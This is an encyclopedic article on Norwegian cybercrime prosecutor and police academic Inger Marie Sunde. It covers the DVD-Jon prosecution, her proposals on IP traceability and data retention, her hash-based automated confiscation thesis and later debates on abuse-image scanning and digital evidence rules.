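# Inger Marie Sunde: from cybercrime prosecutor to professor at the Norwegian Police University College

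## What did Inger Marie Sunde do as a cybercrime prosecutor?

Inger Marie Sunde (born 1962) is a Norwegian lawyer and former prosecutor whose work concerns computer crime and what the police may do to investigate and prevent it. She prosecuted computer crime at Økokrim, Norway's authority for investigating and prosecuting economic and environmental crime. She then took a doctorate at the University of Oslo and became a professor at the Police University College (Politihøgskolen), the state institution that trains Norway's police. During her career she proposed new powers and tools for the police: communications logs that providers would have to keep, court-ordered filters to block illegal files, and PrevBOT, an AI tool for finding chat rooms where children risk sexual abuse.

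Stortinget (2014), Norway's parliament, outlined her posts when its presidium proposed her for the EOS Committee, which oversees the intelligence services. The outline has no years for her time at Økokrim and no mention of her law degree, but other documents supply some dates:

- 2000: Sunde signs an article as senior public prosecutor (*førstestatsadvokat*) at Økokrim.
- 2002 and 2003: she appears for the prosecution in both trials of the programmer Jon Lech Johansen.
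- 2005: Økokrim publishes her book *Lov og rett i cyberspace* ("Law and justice in cyberspace"). The project had already won a prize for specialist books in 2002, according to Økokrim's report for that year. In its report for 2005, Økokrim adds that she is on leave.
- 2010: her doctoral thesis, which a book review headed *Inger Marie Sunde* dates to that year.
- 2014: associate professor at the Police University College.
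- 2016: professor there, the title she used on the slides of a November talk, Sunde (2016), *Det er noe på nettet vi ikke liker* ("There is something online that we don't like").

### Økokrim and the prosecution service

Norway's prosecution service has three levels: lawyers inside the police, the public prosecutors' offices, and the Director of Public Prosecutions (Riksadvokaten) at the top. Police work therefore follows two chains of command, known as the two-track system. The Police Directorate controls budgets and administration, while the Director of Public Prosecutions controls the handling of criminal cases. In a circular to the public prosecutors, *Mål og prioriteringer for straffesaksbehandlingen ved statsadvokatembetene* (2002), Riksadvokaten reminded them that the recent creation of the Directorate had not changed this system.

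Økokrim answers to both. Norway set it up in 1989 and made it responsible for computer crime in the mid-1990s, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2003*. It is both a police body and a public prosecutor's office, with national authority, so one team can investigate a case and then argue it in court. In 2003 it had 11 such teams, nearly all led by senior public prosecutors. Local police handled most cases in Økokrim's fields. Økokrim took the large and complex ones, and sometimes a case of principle to get a ruling on what the law meant. Its management did not expect to win every case, since a conviction rate near 100 per cent would suggest that prosecutors were too reluctant to bring cases, according to the report.

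### The case against "DVD-Jon"

The prosecution of Jon Lech Johansen was a case of principle in this sense. It concerned the Content Scrambling System (CSS), which film companies used to encrypt their DVDs. A title key encrypts the film, a disc key encrypts the title key, and each disc carries about 400 copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a different "player key". A machine or program with any one of the player keys can recover the disc key, then the title key, then the film. Manufacturers got player keys under licence from an industry body, the DVD Copy Control Association, and had to keep them secret. Programmers working on the Linux operating system publish their source code, so many of them could not accept that condition, and in the autumn of 1999 Linux had no DVD player.

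That September a German who called himself "the nomad" had worked out the decryption algorithm by taking apart a software player from the company Xing, which had left its key more or less unprotected. Another programmer, Derek Fawcus, had written code for the handshake by which a DVD drive and a player recognise each other. Johansen, then 15, combined the two and added a graphical interface so that people with no special knowledge could use them. He put the resulting Windows program, DeCSS, online on 6 October 1999. It decrypted a film and saved an unprotected copy on the user's hard disk. The Motion Picture Association and the DVD Copy Control Association reported him to Økokrim in January 2000.

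Økokrim charged him under section 145 of the Penal Code. The section originally banned opening other people's letters, and parliament had extended it to cover anyone who gains unauthorised access to stored data by breaking a protection or doing something similar. Sunde asked for a suspended sentence of 90 days, confiscation of his computer and eight CD-ROMs, and legal costs.

The case depended on what counted as "unauthorised", since Johansen had bought his films in ordinary shops. The indictment treated the sale as conditional on buyers using authorised equipment and respecting the copy protection. During the trial in December 2002, Sunde also specified that the charge covered CSS's secret store of keys. The defence objected that this was a new matter. The court allowed the change, though it had some sympathy with the complaint that she had been imprecise.

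Sunde also challenged Johansen's motive. He said he had wanted to help build a player for Linux. "It only works in Windows," she answered, according to a news story carried by CDRinfo, *Trial of Norwegian DVD buster extended after last-minute change in charges* (2002). She portrayed him as the controller of a network of hackers who wanted to copy films and music. His lawyer, Halvor Manshaus, replied that Johansen had only gained access to films he already owned, and compared this to opening his own mail. The comparison was well chosen, because section 145 began as a ban on opening other people's letters.

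The court unanimously acquitted Johansen on 7 January 2003. It read section 145 as a rule about whether a person is entitled to the data, however he reaches them (*Jon Johansen Court Decision*, 2003). Someone who buys a lawful DVD is entitled to see the film, even on equipment the producer never approved. Nobody had shown that Xing protected the key in its player. Another programmer, Brian Demsky, later used a computer to identify the other keys. The court thought this might well count as breaking a protection, but it did not give access to any data that the owner of a lawful disc was barred from seeing.

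That left the question of complicity in what other people might do with DeCSS, for which Sunde had more evidence. Johansen still had not installed Linux on his machines on 26 October 1999, he had wanted a program simple enough for "the average joe", and in one chat he had looked forward to "copying dvds in notime" once burners became cheaper. The court agreed that his slight interest in Linux counted against his story, but it did not find a piracy motive proved beyond reasonable doubt. It also held that distributing a tool with lawful uses is not criminal merely because the maker knows that others may abuse it. Økokrim's special investigator had testified that he knew of no case of anyone using DeCSS on a pirated film.

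Økokrim appealed within two weeks. Sunde again appeared for the prosecution, as the list of parties in Borgarting Appellate Court's *The Norwegian DVD case* (2003) confirms. The hearing ran from 2 to 11 December 2003, and the prosecution now tried several separate ways of making the access unlawful:

- The label "DVD" on the cover told buyers that they must use authorised players. The court could not see that buyers had accepted any such term, and it held that a seller cannot use small print to take away the right to make private copies. Discs scratch easily, it added, so an owner may reasonably want a spare.
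- "The nomad" had gone beyond the reverse engineering that the Copyright Act allows, and had worked on an illegal copy of the Xing player. The court found the work lawful and the illegal copy unproved. The evidence for it was a pair of chat messages, and Økokrim could have asked the German police to question the man. In any case Johansen had learned of the matter only in November, a month after he released DeCSS.
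- The keys were data for administering rights, which consumers had no business reading. To the court the keys were part of the lock, and section 145 concerned access to the film behind it.

Sunde did worse on the question of motive than at the first trial. The appellate judges accepted that Johansen had been aiming for a Linux player and had written for Windows because Linux did not yet support the DVD file format. They also doubted that piracy was practical in 1999, when sending one uncompressed film over an ISDN line took about 12 days. They unanimously rejected the appeal on 22 December 2003.

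*Norway* (2004), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that Økokrim confirmed on 5 January 2004 that it would not appeal to the Supreme Court. In *Norwegian Police Won't Appeal Acquittal Of 'DVD Jon'*, Sunde told the Associated Press that the court "has a different mind than the prosecuting authority" and that her side would follow it. If the purpose was to find out how far section 145 reached, Økokrim got an answer after four years of proceedings against someone who had been 15 at the time of the alleged offence.

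### Tracing a suspect from an IP address

Johansen had been easy to find, since he had published DeCSS openly and spoken to the media about it. Most suspects in computer crime cases are less obliging, and in Sunde (2000), *IKT-kriminalitet*, an article in a Nordic criminology journal, she explained how the police look for them. Every machine on the internet communicates through a numerical IP address. Dial-up connections were still common, and providers had more customers than addresses: in 1998 Telenor Nextel had 60,000 addresses for about 200,000 customers. A dial-up user therefore borrowed an address for one session, and the next caller got it afterwards. The trace went like this:

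1. The victim's computer logs show the IP address from which the attack seems to have come, and the time.
2. A public register, whois, shows who holds the address. A customer with a fixed line appears there directly. For a dial-up address the register leads only to the internet provider.
3. The provider's logs show which account had the address at that moment, and from which telephone number the user dialled in.
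4. The provider's customer register gives the name and address behind the account, while the telephone number leads to the place where the computer stood, and so to somewhere the police can search.

The trail can break at each of these points. An attacker may route traffic through other people's machines, often in several countries, so that the address in step 1 belongs to another victim. A fixed line may lead to a library or an internet café, where anyone could have used the computer. Some providers kept no logs, either to save money or because they believed in a right to anonymous use, and the others deleted theirs after anything from a few days to several years. Customers registered under false names (Sunde's example is Dolly Duck of Duckburg), and stolen passwords circulated widely. The telephone number was a more reliable lead, but the trail ended there if the user had dialled in through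 a mobile phone with an anonymous prepaid card, because the phone company could not identify the customer either.

To close these gaps, she demanded that the police be able to identify the user of any communication service. She wanted providers to keep logs that lead back to the subscriber, store them with the customer data for at least a year, and store them longer in a particular case if the police asked. She also wanted providers to give the information directly to the police, without a court order.

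She saw little for a judge to do, because the judge would learn that the police were investigating an offence and receive some technical logs that only a specialist could assess. A formal request for such data from outside the Nordic countries could take half a year, and by then the evidence was gone. Norwegian law already allowed direct disclosure, and she wanted other countries to copy it.

Sunde was willing to go further than logs. She wrote that everyone with access to a public network should be traceable, and suggested an "e-pass" that users would need before they could connect. Universities, cafés and hobby providers might all have to register their users. Her model was banking, where states had overridden an old tradition of secrecy and made banks identify customers and report suspicious transactions. To limit access to the stored records, she suggested that once a provider no longer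 needed them, they could be moved to a separate, highly secure institution that would hold them for the police.

The demand for logs continued after the article. In its 2003 report, Økokrim described a duty on providers to store tracing data as decisive for investigating computer crime, and expected the government's Computer Crime Committee to take up the question in 2004. Sunde was a member and secretary of that committee.

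### Article 8 and the later rulings

The EU's Telecommunications Directive of 1997 hindered investigations by requiring providers to delete or anonymise traffic data, the records of who communicated, when and from which address, as soon as a call ended. Providers could keep what they needed for billing, which was almost nothing for customers who paid a flat fee. Sunde found two ways around this requirement. The directive did not apply to the state's activities in criminal law, and its Article 14 let states legislate exceptions where necessary to investigate crime.

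She then turned to Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with them only if the interference is in accordance with the law, serves a listed aim, such as preventing crime, and is necessary in a democratic society. Sunde accepted that compulsory registration and logging would be an interference. She thought its aim and necessity were beyond doubt, since police experience showed that investigators could not solve these cases without the data. She also believed Norway could meet the requirement of a legal basis without a new statute. Regulations already required providers to keep a list of subscribers, which made anonymous prepaid cards look unlawful, and the telecommunications authority had an unused power to order the storage of data.

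The argument is weakest on necessity. The police need the records, so storage is useful to them, but that does not settle whether the benefit justifies keeping records on every customer when nearly all of them are not suspected of anything. Sunde did not weigh the two in the article, though she said in a note that the conflict between policing and privacy has to be judged case by case.

The EU Court of Justice later made that weighing decisive. In 2006 the EU had required member states to have traffic and location data stored for between six months and two years. The court struck this requirement down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), partly because it covered practically everyone. *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) went against both of Sunde's ways around the privacy directive, which a newer version had by then replaced. The court held that EU privacy rules apply to storage duties even when these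 serve criminal justice, and that the exception for fighting crime does not permit general storage of everyone's traffic and location data. But in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it allowed states to require providers to store the data her method needed most, the IP addresses of all users' connections, for a limited period to fight serious crime.

Norway, which follows these privacy rules through the European Economic Area, used that room to require internet access providers to keep, for twelve months, the information that links an IP address at a given time to a subscriber. The requirement has applied since 2022. Twelve months is the minimum period Sunde asked for in 2000, but the Norwegian rule covers a much narrower set of records than the EU tried to collect in 2006.

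The European Court of Human Rights, applying Article 8, has been more favourable to some of Sunde's demands than to others. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), it accepted a duty to register the buyers of prepaid phone cards. But in *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), the police had obtained the name behind a changing IP address from a provider without a court order, much as Sunde recommended, and the court found a violation. Sunde had expected it to be easy to show that such an interference was "in accordance with the law", but the court required clear rules and independent supervision of the police, and Slovenia had provided neither.

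## What did she propose in her doctorate?

In her doctoral thesis, Sunde proposed that courts confiscate illegal files on the internet as well as on the offender's own computer. Internet providers would carry out the judgment with filters that block every exact copy. She called this automated confiscation, *Automatisert inndragning*, which is also the title of the thesis. The University of Oslo's centre for computers and law published it as number 3/2011 in its Complex series. Sunde (2011) condensed the argument into an article, *Automatisert rettshåndhevelse på nettet* ("Automated law enforcement on the internet").

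She applied the idea to malware and child sexual abuse images. She thought it could also work for pirated films and music, but left them out of the article for lack of space.

### The copies that a conviction leaves behind

A court can imprison or fine someone who spreads an illegal picture, but the punishment does not remove the copies. The offender cannot take the picture back either, even if he regrets what he did, because computers copy files all the time. An e-mail leaves one copy with the sender and another with the recipient, a web page often comes from a copy on a nearby server, and a file-sharing service builds new copies from pieces on many machines. Much of what people add to the internet therefore duplicates material that was already there.

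Sunde borrowed the criminologist David S. Wall's phrase "the globalized aggregate volume" to say that the accumulated material is a bigger problem than any individual case. It is also a lasting problem for the children in the pictures. In a 2002 judgment, Norway's Supreme Court called such images a lifelong violation and added that the risk of other people finding them would be a considerable burden later in life.

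Exact copies are easy to recognise. A program can compute a checksum, also called a hash value, from the bits in a file, and Sunde defined copies as files with the same checksum. If the bits differ, the checksums differ, even when two pictures look the same to a person. A computer can therefore recognise a known file without analysing what it depicts. Security companies had used the technique against malware for decades, and she saw no reason why it should not work on pictures. Video files are much larger than viruses, and someone would have to pay for the filters, but she considered these problems solvable.

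### From seizure to filter

Her main example is an ordinary criminal case in which the police seize a suspect's computer equipment:

1. The police find 32,000 files with abuse images. They already have a database of known files, and it recognises 27,000 of them automatically by checksum. Investigators identify the other 5,000 by hand and add them to the database.
2. An investigator writes a report that lists every illegal file by name, storage device and location. Identical copies count only once. The report becomes part of the case documents, so the defence can read it and challenge it.
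3. The court convicts the defendant. It confiscates the equipment, the 32,000 files on it, and all copies of those files on the internet.
4. Once the judgment is final, the authorities order its enforcement. The checksums go into a separate reference database, which either the courts or the prosecution service would control.
5. The providers' filters receive the checksums from this database and block every file that matches. They might also delete it, if that is technically possible.

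Most of this was routine, since the police had written such reports for more than a decade and courts regularly confiscated computers. The new part was to confiscate the files, along with their copies, separately from the machine. The judgment could refer to the police report instead of listing 32,000 files. The Supreme Court had accepted that method in 1980 for 97,000 pornographic magazines, 18,000 films and 20 videotapes.

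Sunde argued that the extra confiscation would require almost no additional resources from the police and the courts, because the investigation would take place anyway. She wanted courts to start confiscating before any filters existed. She noted that judges already send people to prison knowing that they may wait a long time for a cell, and argued that a larger stock of checksums would make the filters more useful once they were introduced.

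She compared the database to the official list of narcotic drugs, with one difference. The police have to test every white powder they seize, but a court would only have to assess a file once, and its decision would then apply to every copy.

Sunde saw no danger of the filters blocking lawful material, because the court in the original trial would have verified that each file was illegal after hearing both sides. That seems too optimistic for a case with 32,000 files. Judges are unlikely to look at all of them, and a defendant gains little by disputing one picture when thousands of others are plainly illegal. If the police misclassified a file and the court missed it, the filters would block it for everyone, including people who had no part in the trial.

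### Why a file counts as a "thing"

Norwegian courts could confiscate a "thing" (*ting*) that had been used in, produced by, or otherwise involved in an offence. The Penal Code of 2005, which was not yet in force, expressly classed electronically stored information as a thing. According to the preparatory works, this only continued the existing law. In Sweden, however, lawyers disagreed about whether the police could seize something that existed only in electronic form. Sunde attributed part of this doubt to a failure to distinguish data from information.

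She explained the difference with the example of a letter to a friend. If someone steals and destroys the letter, the information survives, because the writer can still phone the friend and tell her the same things. Like the letter, a data file carries information, and someone can block or destroy it. Nobody can confiscate the information itself, because there is no way to intervene between the screen and the person looking at it.

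A data file is not a physical object, but Sunde argued that Norwegian criminal law had never depended on what an object is made of. People can steal electricity by the kilowatt-hour and water by the cubic metre, but water running in a river does not count as a "thing". She concluded that the test is whether someone can specify, measure and control the object. For confiscation, the object must also still exist when the court decides, which rules out stolen electricity that someone has already used. A data file meets all these requirements.

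Another objection is that confiscation means taking something away, whereas copying a file leaves the owner with the original. For this reason lawyers had long debated whether anyone can steal data. Sunde thought the closest parallel in criminal law was criminal damage rather than theft, because the state destroys drugs and other contraband, whereas it has to take possession of a confiscated car to sell it. Criminal damage covers deleting data and making them unavailable. A filter that stops a file from reaching anyone has much the same effect as destroying it, since people can no longer trade it.

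Sunde also had to deal with the copies on other people's machines. Under the Penal Code, a court could confiscate an object from an unknown owner, or from someone not represented in the case, only if the police had already seized it. A typical case was a package of drugs that smugglers had dropped near the border for someone else to collect. In Sunde's example, the police had seized only the files on one suspect's equipment. She solved this by treating a source file and all its copies as the same thing, since computers do not distinguish between them. Seizing the source file then counted as seizing the copies, and the judgment could bind whoever held them. The prosecution would not have to prove that these people had acted with intent, because confiscation required only that an offence had objectively taken place.

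Much depends on this step, which is more of a legal construction than her argument about electricity and water is. A package of drugs is in one place, in police custody, while copies of a file may be on thousands of machines with different owners, none of whom knows about the case. Her solution is easiest to accept for abuse images, which hardly anyone may lawfully possess.

### Why it suited abuse images and not malware

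The thesis also covered malware, but Sunde concluded that automated confiscation would be far too slow for it. A new malicious program calls for an immediate response, but the filters would have to wait for an investigation, a trial and a final judgment. The state also had less need to step in, because customers gladly paid security companies to block malware.

No such market existed for blocking abuse images, because people will not pay for a filter whether or not they want the images. The delay also matters less, since a picture can harm the child in it for a lifetime and blocking it after several years is still worthwhile. Norway had a filter associated with Kripos, the national criminal investigation service, but Sunde considered it too weak because it did not directly target the illegal files.

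She thought Norway had a duty to do better and no excuse not to, since the technology existed and the police were already doing most of the work. The Penal Code allowed courts to confiscate without requiring it, but she interpreted it as imposing a duty to confiscate contraband, because any other result would be offensive. She also relied on Article 8, which in her view obliged the state to protect the private life of the children in the pictures.

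She conceded that the filters would catch only files that a court had already dealt with, so new pictures would get through. They would also miss altered files, because an exact match requires identical bits. She considered neither limit decisive, because no measure removes a type of crime completely, altering one file does not change the copies already in circulation, and the police could take countermeasures. She described this as part of the usual arms race between police and criminals.

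Norway could impose filtering only on providers in its own territory, so she hoped countries would exchange checksums. Their laws cover children up to different ages, but she expected they could at least agree on pictures of children up to 14. Each country could add pictures of older children to its own filters.

### Lavonen's review and *Scarlet v SABAM*

Heli Lavonen, who assessed the thesis from the standpoint of Finnish law in the review *Inger Marie Sunde*, readily agreed that a source file and its copies are one thing. She made an exception for copies that belong to someone else, are lawful to possess and may have a lawful use. A court could not confiscate those just because they match a file in a criminal case.

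She also thought that the concept could not achieve everything Sunde wanted. Even if the copies and the source file are legally one object, confiscating the source file does not automatically settle what happens to the copies. For the process to be fair, the court has to deal with the copies during the trial. If it does, and if someone can establish that they are copies, it matters little whether they legally count as one object or many. The procedure in Sunde's article partly meets this requirement because the judgment deals with the copies in a separate point, but nobody in court represents the people who hold them.

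Lavonen's other main objection was that the thesis did not weigh the interests of the internet providers that would have to run the filters, although it examined how filtering would affect users' private life and freedom of expression. This omission became more serious in November 2011, when the EU Court of Justice decided *Scarlet v SABAM*.

SABAM, a Belgian copyright organisation, wanted the internet provider Scarlet to stop its customers from sharing SABAM's music through file-sharing networks. A Belgian court had ordered Scarlet to install a filter, reasoning that blocking was purely technical and automatic, so the provider would not play an active part. Sunde had cited this decision in her thesis and likened the Belgian filter to the one she proposed. In her article, she wrote that automatic filtering would hardly conflict with the EU's ban on requiring providers to carry out general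 monitoring of their customers.

The EU Court disagreed with the Belgian court. It held that the order would impose this kind of general monitoring, which the E-Commerce Directive prohibits. It also found that the order did not fairly balance copyright against the provider's freedom to do business, the protection of personal data and the freedom to send and receive information. In February 2012 it reached the same result for the social network Netlog. Lavonen concluded that Norway might be unable to require filtering if providers had to do the same things under Sunde's system as under SABAM's.

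Sunde replied in a 2012 article, *Økosystemeffekten* ("The ecosystem effect"), in the journal of the Finnish law society. She maintained that the ruling should not prevent automated confiscation, partly because Article 8 requires the state to actively protect private life. A child in an abuse image could therefore demand that the state enforce the confiscation effectively, and the state would have to make providers install a filter.

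Lavonen accepted that this could change the outcome. In *Scarlet v SABAM*, the court weighed a company's freedom to do business against an organisation's copyright, and a child's private life may well weigh more. But a court would still have to weigh it against the provider's interests and the privacy and free expression of all its customers. Sunde's reply explains well why the state must do something for these children. It is less convincing as an answer to the ban on general monitoring, because her filter would also have to check the traffic of people whom nobody suspects. Limiting the list to files a court has ruled on makes errors less likely, but it does not reduce how much traffic the provider has to check.

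No Nordic country appears to have adopted the idea. Finland had not used it when Lavonen wrote, and its central criminal police told her the main obstacle was technical rather than legal.

### EU rules on detecting abuse images in 2026

The EU has so far relied on companies to look for abuse images voluntarily. Its ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, so messaging services need an exemption to scan them. The EU created a temporary one in 2021, but in March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). The exemption expired on 3 April, leaving providers without a specific EU legal basis for scanning (CADE Project, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*).

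In July the EU restored the exemption until 3 April 2028 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1881. The exemption does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. The Parliament had insisted on excluding them in a vote on 9 July, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The same limit would apply to Sunde's filter, because a provider cannot compute the checksum of a file it cannot read.

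Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* ("Civil society warns of expanding surveillance") that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan under the exemption. Their scans, like Sunde's filters, can look for copies of known images. But the companies decide whether to scan, and no court has to confiscate a file first.

The EU has been negotiating permanent rules since the Commission proposed them in 2022. The Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, want to make voluntary scanning permanent. At least nine states want it to cover new images and attempts to groom children as well as known images, according to a leaked German cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community. The Parliament would allow searches only for known images, only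 among specific users, and only with prior approval, which would have to come from a judge, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* ("EU Council apparently wants to use tricks for more surveillance").

Sunde also wanted a judge involved, to decide which files are illegal before a filter looks for them in everyone's traffic. Under the Parliament's proposal, the judge instead decides whose messages a company may search. The German Bar Association, which Reuter quotes, wants any search of private messages to require a concrete suspicion against an individual. Sunde's filter would not meet that requirement, even though a court had approved every checksum in it.

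In early December 2026 the two sides had still not agreed. They had provisionally decided to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent rules, but a document leaked on 1 December contained an Irish proposal to remove the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The Bar Association warned that companies might then scan messages on people's devices before encrypting them. The negotiators plan to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary exemption stays in force until April 2028.

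## What has she done as a professor and as an overseer of the intelligence services?

Sunde had moved to the Police University College by June 2014 and was still a professor there in July 2026, according to the list of editors in *Opportunities and Challenges in Digital Policing* (2026), by Stol, Lentz and colleagues. She edited the book with six others but wrote none of its five chapters. It is a yearbook of the Policing in the Digital Society Network, which connects researchers and police in Scandinavia, Britain and the Netherlands. The chapters cover subjects such as AI transcription of police interviews and new surveillance powers in Sweden, according to *Preface*, by Lentz, Strikwerda and Jansen. NTNU, the Norwegian technical university, also lists Sunde on its *Digital Forensics* page as an affiliate of its research group on digital evidence.

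### Five years on the EOS Committee

Sunde served one term on the seven-member EOS Committee, which oversees the intelligence services, from 1 July 2014 to 30 June 2019. Parliament elects the members on the recommendation of its presidium and looks for a mix of political and other experience. Sitting members of parliament and anyone who has worked in the services cannot serve. Members can serve two terms of up to five years each, according to Stortinget.

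The EOS Committee oversees the Police Security Service, the military Intelligence Service and other bodies that do intelligence, surveillance or security work. It inspects their premises, handles complaints and opens cases on its own initiative. According to the committee's website, a secretariat investigates, but the members decide every case. Much of the material is classified, so members need the highest Norwegian and NATO security clearance and have a duty of secrecy.

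On 17 June 2016, the committee sent parliament a special report that questioned whether the law on the Intelligence Service met the human rights requirement of a legal basis. In February 2017, parliament asked the government to propose a revised law, which led to a new Intelligence Service Act, according to a legal analysis by the Norwegian government (Regjeringen, 2021). The whole committee issued the report, and Sunde's part in it is not public.

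The new act also has rules on collecting communications that cross Norway's border. These build on Lysne II-utvalget's *Digitalt grenseforsvar (DGF)* (2016) ("Digital border defence"), a unanimous report to the Ministry of Defence on intelligence access to fibre-optic cables. The group behind the report proposed storing all electronic traffic in cables to and from Norway, according to a speech on surveillance and the constitution, Norges domstoler's *Grunnloven, overvåking og domstolenes rolle* (2017). Olav Lysne, who led the group, has been a member of the EOS Committee since 2021.

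### Her comments on filters and the border defence

Sunde discussed the border defence publicly in November 2016, while she was on the EOS Committee. She was speaking as a professor, mainly about the enforcement of court judgments, at a seminar held by Norid, the registry for Norwegian domain names.

Sunde argued that enforcement used to be straightforward. In 1952 the Supreme Court banned the film *To mistenkelige personer* ("Two suspicious persons") to protect privacy, and the ban held. In 2000 the authorities could confiscate and destroy 500 paper photographs of sexual assaults on drugged women. But as her thesis had already pointed out, copies remain online after a judgment.

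She also cited *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a state must make it possible to investigate serious violations of privacy online. Finland had to change its law so that the police could trace offenders by IP address. The ruling gives some support to Sunde's 2000 demand for traceability. She acknowledged that full enforcement might restrict privacy, free expression and legal protection too much.

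Her slides then go through common objections to filtering and apply them to the border defence:

- **Purpose creep.** Authorities might start using the data for purposes other than foreign intelligence. The police should therefore not use them as evidence, even in serious criminal cases.
- **Free expression.** Whether people become afraid to speak depends partly on what they know about the system and partly on how well others control it.
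- **Cost and difficulty.** National security makes the system necessary.
- **Evasion.** No system can be 100 per cent effective.
- **Oversight.** A court, the EOS Committee and a separate supervisory body would share the task.

These are notes for a talk, and some of them summarise the Lysne proposal rather than defend it. The answer on free expression is weak, since an intelligence service has to keep much of its work secret and people cannot easily learn enough to feel reassured.

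Sunde approved of how precisely the Lysne group had defined the purpose of the data, and she wanted the purpose of her proposed filters against illegal files to be defined just as precisely. Someone would have to check that the filters were not used for any other purpose, and the police would need separate legal authority to use them to trace offenders. She also suggested that the state could pay for the filters, because the cost to the provider had counted against the Belgian filter in *Scarlet v SABAM*.

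### Four areas of law in one investigation

Sunde's book *Lov og rett i cyberspace* dates from her years at Økokrim. She later wrote for international readers too, starting with the chapter on cybercrime law in the textbook *Digital Forensics*, which Wiley published in June 2017. She also contributed to a second Wiley textbook, *Cyber Investigations* (2022).

Her 2017 chapter covers human rights, criminal offences, investigative powers and legal assistance between states. According to a University of Oslo notice from October 2017, investigators in different countries use similar technical methods but have to follow their own country's law, and the book it appears in is meant to bridge that gap.

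Sunde (2021), in *Effektiv, tillitvekkende og rettssikker behandling av databevis* ("Effective, trustworthy and legally secure handling of digital evidence"), describes a police search at the music service Tidal. During the search, the police downloaded source code from an Amazon server in the United States with the help of Tidal's technical director. They also extracted material from the director's Google e-mail account. It was unclear whether Google stored that material in the Netherlands, Finland, Belgium or Iceland.

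Norwegian police can carry out such a search only if it is at least 50 per cent likely that someone has committed an offence, so they have to know what the offence consists of. They also need a legal power that covers data. The Criminal Procedure Act refers to a "home, room or storage place", and lawyers count a computer as a storage place. An e-mail account contains private correspondence, so Article 8 limits how widely the police can search it.

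The location of the servers is the remaining issue. Police normally have no authority in another country and have to ask its government for legal assistance, but they could not tell which government to ask about the Google account. The Supreme Court upheld the search in 2019.

### Rules for digital evidence

Sunde wrote the 2021 report for the Ministry of Justice, which wanted to modernise the rules on search and seizure. The rules date from 1981 and were written for physical evidence. The Supreme Court had repeatedly pointed to the need for more detailed rules on data. Sunde gathered information from police computer investigators and drafted a regulation and amendments to the act, but she did not cover cross-border evidence-gathering.

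She explained that cloud storage makes even a single phone hard to deal with. The phone continually copies its contents to an online service, and the owner can often reach the same data through a website. A suspect can therefore delete evidence after the police have taken the phone. With internet-connected household devices, one event may leave traces in the device, on the phone and in the cloud. These places synchronise, so the police may alter evidence in one by examining another.

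Inger Marie Sunde cited Nina Sunde's argument that the police should also consider how heavily people depend on their phones when deciding whether a search or seizure is proportionate. The two edited a 2019 volume on policing and digitalisation together. According to Uppsala University's profile *Nina Sunde*, she is a police superintendent who took a doctorate in criminology in 2022, on how human factors affect digital evidence.

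Inger Marie Sunde divided the search for digital evidence into two phases:

1. The police find the data and make a copy. It usually contains far more than they need, because they cannot sort everything on the spot.
2. They search the copy and seize the parts that matter as evidence.

Norwegian courts already treated the copy as secured but not yet seized by the police. Sunde proposed a separate legal provision for making it. For the second phase, she wanted other specialists to review the analysis and prosecutors to check that the evidence was reliable. She also wanted suspects to routinely receive a copy of the data taken from them.

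The hardest problem was confidential correspondence with lawyers, which the police may not seize. Most of the court decisions on digital searches concerned such correspondence, including *Saber*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Norway in December 2020. Sunde's main proposal was to keep the copy intact and have a technical unit in the police block the protected material. The defence lawyer would help the court identify that material without revealing its contents to the prosecution, which could then search the rest.

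This would leave confidential material with the police, so a suspect would have to trust one part of the force to keep it from another. Sunde also presented an alternative that would put the whole process under the courts. She conceded that she had found it hard to establish which solutions were technically impossible and which were just too slow for an investigation.

Companies that develop forensic tools for a global market have little reason to adapt them to Norwegian law. Sunde considered pressuring them through legislation, but feared that this would produce rules nobody could follow. She preferred to create incentives through public procurement. She also proposed a national body with experts from several fields to keep the rules up to date with technology.

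The police could get permission to search a device secretly, but Sunde found that the law did not authorise them to break into it. She thought this gap was unintended and proposed moving these searches under the rules on data reading, which allow covert monitoring of a computer. In her view, the committee that reviews police communications surveillance had to check the searches afterwards in any case.

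### What the police may do with the rest of the data

Keeping the copy intact means keeping a lot of irrelevant information. In *Sigurður Einarsson and others v. Iceland* (2019), investigators secured 20 million e-mails and used 6,300 of them, about 0.03 per cent, as evidence. In a 2023 article, Sunde argued that the police may not use the unexamined remainder, known as excess data, for other purposes.

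The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which Norway also follows, lets the police reuse data they have "collected" if national law allows it and the new use is necessary and proportionate. Sunde read "collected" narrowly, to mean only the data that an examiner had assessed for the original case. Ideally the police would never have taken the rest, and she did not think they should gain more rights just because they could not, in practice, leave it behind. If they could not delete the excess data without damaging the evidence, she thought they should treat it as inaccessible.

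She tested the argument with two Danish legal scholars, Tanja Kammersgaard Christensen and Lene Wacher Lentz, in a chapter of *Legal and Ethical Issues in Digital Policing* (2025), edited by Stol, Lentz and colleagues. They compared what the police could do with stored data under Danish and Norwegian law:

| Proposed use | Denmark | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Routinely search data from an economic crime case for child abuse images | Probably allowed | Not allowed without specific suspicion |
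| Use the full copy in another investigation | No clear limit | Only assessed data, on Sunde's reading |
| Combine copies from many cases to find unknown patterns | No clear limit | Only assessed data, on Sunde's reading, and only if each item is necessary |

The authors concluded that the Danish procedural code does not meet the directive's requirements. Their answer on abuse images is striking because Sunde had earlier proposed using filters to check everyone's internet traffic for such images. But the filters were meant to block files, whereas searching a seized computer could lead directly to a new criminal case against its owner.

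Norway's ban on searching without suspicion does not depend on how "collected" is read, because the police need probable cause for each offence they look for. The narrow reading of the word matters more when investigators in another case want the data, or when the police want them for intelligence. The reading is less secure in those situations, because in ordinary language the police have collected everything they copied, and no court has decided the question.

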